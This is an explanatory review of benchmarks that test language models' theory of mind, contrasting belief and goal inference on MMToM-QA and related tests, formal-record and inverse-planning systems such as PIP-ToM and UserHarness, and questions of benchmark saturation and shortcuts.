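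Still, the failures look like theory-of-mind problems. The researchers had removed tasks that agents couldn't complete even when they shared all their information. Of the 40 failures they examined, 37 involved poor coordination, such as telling a partner where an object belonged only after the partner had put it somewhere else.

The agents know their shared goal from the start. In half of the 300 tasks, they also have private aims. Guessing a partner's aim could help, but no score measures whether a model guessed it correctly.

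### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating, because each expects the other to pick it. In July, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used this idea in a game for two copies of the same model. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same one. The expected choice depends on what they know:

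- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

Each of the 14 models played 90 games, covering ten pairs of jobs, three states of knowledge and three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's job. Most of the other models made it in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game in 16, or about 6%, so these models were probably doing more than guessing. When neither player knew, most models did worse, and Gemini also did poorly unless it was prompted to think about the other player.

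The scoring in that last condition is open to dispute. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might suspect that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If the surgeon reasons the same way, they win the game, but the researchers count the match as accidental. The researchers haven't tested people, so nobody knows how often people would choose "bicycle". Each combination of prompt and condition has only ten games, so one game changes the score by ten points. The game also doesn't require goal inference, because the prompt tells both players their goal.

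### Scoring help with an unknown goal

A behavioural test of goal inference would hide the other person's goal from the model and make the model's reward depend on that goal. In the kitchen, an assistant could watch the woman and then either fetch something or ask what she wants. Suppose fetching the right object earns 1 point, fetching the wrong one loses 1, and asking earns only half a point because it interrupts her. If the assistant's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, fetching earns an average of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is better than asking only when $p$ is above 0.75.

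In the worked example, the cupcake and the salmon each had a probability of 0.46 after she walked past the glass, so the assistant should ask. After she closed the microwave without taking the cupcake, the salmon's probability rose to 0.87, so the assistant should fetch the salmon.

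## Reading the scores of current models

Question-answering scores are still the main evidence of how well current models infer goals, but an overall score often hides how well they do on questions about goals. MMToM-QA shows how much an overall score can hide, because it has separate questions about beliefs and goals.

### Beliefs and goals apart

The models in the table below answered MMToM-QA's questions without help from any added program. Yi and colleagues tested Kimi K2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the text, with a prompt to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues report the text-only scores for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-5.4 scores come from Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*

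| Percentage correct | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 43.5 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | 64.3 | 46.8 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 51.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| People, text only | 91.0 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| People, video and text | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.0 |

GPT-5.4 matches people on beliefs but does no better than a coin toss on goals, so its overall score wrongly suggests that it is fairly good at the whole test. Across the six models, belief scores range from 64% to 98%, while goal scores range from 42% to 52%. Five of the six goal scores are within the range that guessing would usually produce, and Kimi K2's is below it.

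The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Yi and colleagues used 50 questions of each type, or 150 about beliefs and 200 about goals, which is consistent with their averages. The full benchmark has 300 about each. If the two groups counted equally, the same answers would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 an overall score of 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

A model with a goal score near 50% can score very differently on different types of question. In 2024, GPT-4 answered only 2.7% of questions correctly when someone had opened a container and taken nothing. On the same questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.0% and o3-mini 38.7%. This question type accounts for about three-fifths of DeepSeek-R1's improvement over GPT-4 on goals. The newer models make GPT-4's mistake less consistently, but they still don't reliably make the right inference.

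A goal score on one benchmark also doesn't predict the score on another. Liao and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on MuMA-ToM, where it correctly answered 84.7% of the questions about social goals, such as helping and hindering. Those questions often state what the person knows, and the answer options sometimes reveal which one is correct. MMToM-QA's goal questions more often depend on something the person saw but left alone.

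A search of recent papers found no scores on MMToM-QA's goal questions for unaided models newer than GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether the latest models still score near chance on them.

### A formal record of the story

A model can fail a goal question because it misreads the story, loses track of events or draws the wrong conclusion. To separate these causes, Yi and colleagues had a program take over part of the work. For each question, the language model has three jobs:

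1. It lists the people, places and objects, and where everything is at the start.
2. It translates the story into actions from a fixed set, such as move, open, close, grab, drop and tell.
3. It answers the question from a record that the program produces by carrying out those actions.

The actions are written in PDDL, a notation from automated planning that defines what each action requires and changes. For example, Karen must be in the same place as a microwave to open it. Once she opens it, the program adds everything inside to the list of objects she has seen. If the model proposes an impossible action, the program skips it.

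| Percentage correct | Beliefs, story only | Beliefs, with record | Goals, story only | Goals, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 70.6 | 80.3 | 42.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 91.0 | 43.5 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 51.5 | 89.0 |

The record raised goal scores by 27 to 42 points and helped belief scores much less. But the two sets of scores seem to come from different samples. With 200 goal questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.5, which 85.7 and 68.7 are not, while both are possible with 300 questions. A change of sample could shift the comparison by a few points, but it can't explain a gain of 42 points.

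Yi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives GPT-4o's overall scores.

| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story only | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| A record based on action rules that the model wrote itself | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| The formal actions, without the program's record | 77.4 | 79.6 |
| The full record | 88.3 | 88.8 |

Most of the gain came from rewriting the story as a list of formal actions, before the program had tracked anything. This step alone added 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMA-ToM. The scores after this step aren't divided into beliefs and goals. But if GPT-4o did no better on beliefs with the action list than with the full record, it must have scored at least 64% on goals, about halfway between 43.5% and 85.7%.

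A written record doesn't always raise scores. Yi and colleagues also tried Discrete World Models, a 2024 method in which the language model describes how the situation changes and no program checks the description. GPT-4o's score fell to 46.0% on beliefs and 28.5% on goals.

Finally, they examined 40 questions that GPT-4o got wrong even with the full method, 20 from each benchmark. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had listed a kitchen cabinet as a place, like a room, so the program did not allow David to open it and the record stopped there.

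In the other 27 cases, the record was right but the conclusion was wrong. In one, Karen left the chips in the microwave, and the options were that she wanted the chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that leaving the chips "suggests she might be looking for something else", but it still chose the chips because nothing she did pointed to a remote control, which she hadn't yet found.

### How much of this is bookkeeping

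Yi and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack "bookkeeping rather than inference". With the full method, GPT-4o still has an error rate of about 12%. If 27 errors in 40 come from reasoning, perfect records would leave an error rate of only about 8%.

Lost facts cause many of the wrong answers, but the record supplies more than the locations of things. After every action, it repeats what Karen has seen so far, because the designers knew this would matter. Someone who has only the story must work out unaided that the chips she saw and left are important and the plates on the stove are not. Picking out such facts is a large part of understanding what another person wants.

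Yi and colleagues didn't test a record that gives everyone's position but leaves out what each person has seen, which would be a useful control. Their closest test was the bare action list, which also leaves out what each person has seen. It still seems to have produced about half of GPT-4o's gain on goals, so some of the gain comes from a tidier account of events.

The system by Liao and colleagues, PIP-ToM (October 2026), gives more direct evidence about the rest. It keeps a separate store of what each person saw, heard and did. It also works out what kind of mental state each answer option is about, and which evidence bears on that kind. An inverse-planning system supplies likelihoods for each option, and PIP-ToM adjusts them:

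$$L' = \min(1,\ L \times \Phi)$$

Here $L$ is a likelihood from the inverse-planning system and $\Phi$ is a factor for the relevant evidence. The factor is above 1 if the evidence supports the option, below 1 if the evidence counts against it, and 1 if the evidence has no bearing. Suppose the woman in the kitchen has closed the microwave without taking the cupcake, and the inverse-planning system wrongly gives "cupcake" and "salmon" a likelihood of 0.6 each. A made-up factor of 0.5 would lower the cupcake's value to 0.3. If the salmon's value stays at 0.6, its probability rises from one half to two-thirds.

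Liao and colleagues removed each of the two main parts in turn, with GPT-4o as the language model.

| Percentage correct on MMToM-QA | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full PIP-ToM | 99.7 | 90.3 |
| Uses evidence from the whole story, including what the person couldn't know | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Doesn't match evidence to the kind of mental state | 96.7 | 70.5 |

Belief scores hardly changed, but goal scores fell by 14 and 20 points. An account of events is almost enough to answer the belief questions, whereas the goal questions also require a system to know which of those events count as evidence.

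Another test supports the same conclusion. Liao and colleagues tried answering questions by matching each option directly against the stored evidence, without inverse planning. This method produced answers to 290 of the 300 belief questions, all of them correct. It also produced answers to 185 goal questions, but only 66% of those were correct. On the other 115 goal questions, ordinary inverse planning scored 84%, though those questions may have been easier.

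The bookkeeping explanation therefore fits the belief questions much better than the goal questions. Which scores matter to someone choosing a model also depends on whether the finished product will keep a record of what each person has seen. A household robot might keep one, which would make the higher scores relevant. A chatbot reading a user's story usually won't, so its unaided score is the better guide.

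### Systems built on top of models

Several other systems add a program or a fixed procedure to a language model. ThoughtTracing (Kim et al., 2025) has the model write several guesses about a person's mental state and reweights them as the story unfolds. AutoToM (2025) decides which mental states a question requires and then applies inverse planning.

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, May 2026) limits the language model's role further. Its system tracks what each person observes, believes, wants and does, using rules such as "an unseen change leaves the old belief in place". The language model helps translate the story into facts. The system then tests each answer option against those facts, and the model checks the proof.

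The table gives MMToM-QA scores. The figures for ThoughtTracing and AutoToM are those that Liao and colleagues list.

| System | Language model | Input | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtTracing | GPT-4o | Text | 78.4 | 37.8 | 60.0 |
| AutoToM | GPT-4o | Video and text | 96.7 | 69.3 | 83.0 |
| Planner by Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Video and text | 87.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
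| Formal record | GPT-4o | Text | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-4o | Video and text | 99.7 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | Video and text | 99.7 | 91.3 | 95.5 |
| UserHarness | GPT-5.4 | Text | Not given | Not given | 97.8 |

Readers can learn little from these scores about the language models inside the systems. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o on goals when each ran alone, but one point higher when each ran inside PIP-ToM. UserHarness scored 97.7% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 97.8% with GPT-5.4.

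Qian and colleagues also ran a version that used hand-written rules instead of a language model to read the stories and choose answers. It scored 91.3% on MMToM-QA, so even if it answered every belief question correctly, it must have got at least 82.7% of the goal questions right, far more than GPT-5.4 did by itself. The researchers had refined the rules using the test questions, though not the answers, so the program might do worse on new questions.

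This result seems to support Yi and colleagues, since a program with no understanding of people can pass the test. But the researchers gave the program a rule that someone who searches a container and keeps looking probably doesn't want what was inside, which is the inference the goal questions are meant to test. The result shows that a few rules are enough for this benchmark, but not that the questions require no inference about goals or that a model without those rules would find them easy.

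Inverse planning can still make the familiar mistakes, because it depends on the language model's estimates of what people would do. When Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B alone, their planner scored only 21% on the questions where someone opens a container and takes nothing. Adding guidance from a small model trained on simulated household activity raised the score to about 76%.

Letting a language model override UserHarness's answer can also reduce accuracy. When Qian and colleagues let models replace the answer whenever they rejected UserHarness's proof, average accuracy fell for every model tested, because many of the rejected proofs were correct.

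### Comparing like with like

People score 82.5% on MMToM-QA when they have only the text and 93.0% when they also see the video. Yi and colleagues compare their text-only system with the lower figure, which is the right one for it. The same table lists AutoToM at 83.0%, but that score includes information from the video, so it is ten points below the comparable human score rather than slightly above it.

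The choice of human comparison group matters even more for goals. GPT-4o given the formal record scores higher than people who read the text, but not higher than people who also watched what happened.

Published scores for the same system can also differ. Yi and colleagues list BIP-ALM, the system introduced with MMToM-QA, at 56.2%, while Zhang and colleagues give 76.7% for its best version. Liao and colleagues give 77.5%, apparently by mistake. They combine the belief score of the version that uses GPT-J with the goal score of the version that uses LLaMA 2, and label the result GPT-4o. ThoughtTracing scores 69.0% in one comparison and 60.0% in another.

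The unaided scores for GPT-5.4 are even further apart. Liao and colleagues report 73.8% overall, and Qian and colleagues report 48.7%. Qian and colleagues gave the model only text, while Liao and colleagues don't mark their GPT-5.4 result as text-only. Liao and colleagues also cite the documentation for the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering, so the model may have had more time to reason in their test. The 25-point gap is larger than most improvements that papers in this area report.

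The safest comparison is between two scores that the same researchers obtained with the same questions, input and prompt. When a paper copies its competitors' scores from other papers, a reader should check at least the human score and the strongest competitor's score against the originals.

### Which benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark can be saturated for one kind of system and not for another. The table gives Qian and colleagues' text-only results for GPT-5.4 on five benchmarks. The middle column gives the score with the better of two prompts. One prompt has the model check each option for contradictions, and the other has it track observations and beliefs.

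| Percentage correct | GPT-5.4, plain prompt | GPT-5.4, detailed prompt | UserHarness with GPT-5.4 | Rules with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 79.7 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 |
| BigToM | 86.9 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 6.8 |
| Hi-ToM | 72.1 | 77.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| MuMA-ToM | 75.7 | 68.4 | 95.9 | 93.7 |
| MMToM-QA | 48.7 | 63.3 | 97.8 | 91.3 |

BigToM is saturated for models given a detailed prompt, and even Qwen3-14B reached 97.3% that way. The program of hand-written rules could not handle the benchmark's varied stories, however, and scored far below chance, presumably because its default answer was usually wrong.

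ToMi is saturated only for systems with added rules. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.9% on ToMi and 85.1% on BigToM. Those figures probably understate what the model can do, since it had to return only the label of an option. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, did slightly better overall than GPT-5.6-Luna in the same test. A perfect ToMi score doesn't prove perfect understanding either, because some of the stories are ambiguous, and a program that follows the same conventions as the script that generated them will never choose the other reasonable answer.

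Strong models working alone have saturated MMToM-QA's belief questions, with GPT-5.4 scoring 98.0%. The benchmark's goal questions are not saturated, although PIP-ToM scored 91.3% on them, slightly above the human score of 88.5%. CoMMET's desire stories are also saturated, with most of the tested models scoring 100%.

A model could get a near-perfect score on Hi-ToM just by naming the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight datasets for simple rules that give the right answer, and found that this one gets 95% on Hi-ToM overall and 99% on its third- and fourth-order questions. Unaided models still score well below that, so the benchmark isn't saturated.

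Zhong and colleagues found such shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM, which mainly require state tracking. They found none in MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM, OpenToM or ToMATO, and concluded that questions about intentions are harder to solve with shortcuts. The rules in UserHarness don't contradict this, because they are far more elaborate than the shortcuts Zhong and colleagues looked for.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a simple rule works so well on deeply nested questions. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a cupboard, and nobody moves it again. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" sounds like a fourth-order question, but a single event settles it. The paper therefore counts how many different events a solver needs to settle every layer of the belief. Only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order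 questions need four events.

In the HopToM benchmark, every layer depends on a different event. It also provides some of the few theory-of-mind scores for models from late 2026.

| Percentage correct, direct prompt | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |

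GPT-6 Sol answered 42% of fourth-order questions about the written stories correctly when prompted to reason step by step. It reached 76% when it only had to turn the story into a record of who witnessed what, and a program looked up the answer, so tracking is again a large part of the difficulty. People answered only about 9% of fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but they couldn't reread the stories. Strong models can therefore still fail belief questions, although few everyday situations require anyone to follow five layers of belief.

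Even BigToM has a part that models haven't mastered. In *CogRSI*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with the model Qwen3.5 in November. They used pairs of stories that differ in whether the character noticed a change, and counted a pair only if both answers were right. When the story said what the character had noticed, the best methods got about 95% of these pairs right. When the model had to infer the belief from what the character did, the figure was about 37%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that gap may come from BigToM's labels, because people agreed less on this type of question when Kim and colleagues checked them. Still, goal inference requires reasoning backwards from an action, and a near-perfect score on the other questions doesn't show that a model can do it.

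A near-perfect belief score is also weak evidence of how a model will behave. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested six model set-ups on household and scheduling tasks in which people had different information. Some set-ups were better at inferring beliefs than at using them, while others showed the opposite pattern. The study is too small to rank models, as it covered only 43 household configurations and 90 calendar tasks, each run once.

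A saturated benchmark is still useful as a minimum check. A new model that fails BigToM's simpler questions probably has a serious problem or was tested with a faulty set-up. But the difference between scores of 97% and 98% is no reason to prefer one model over another.
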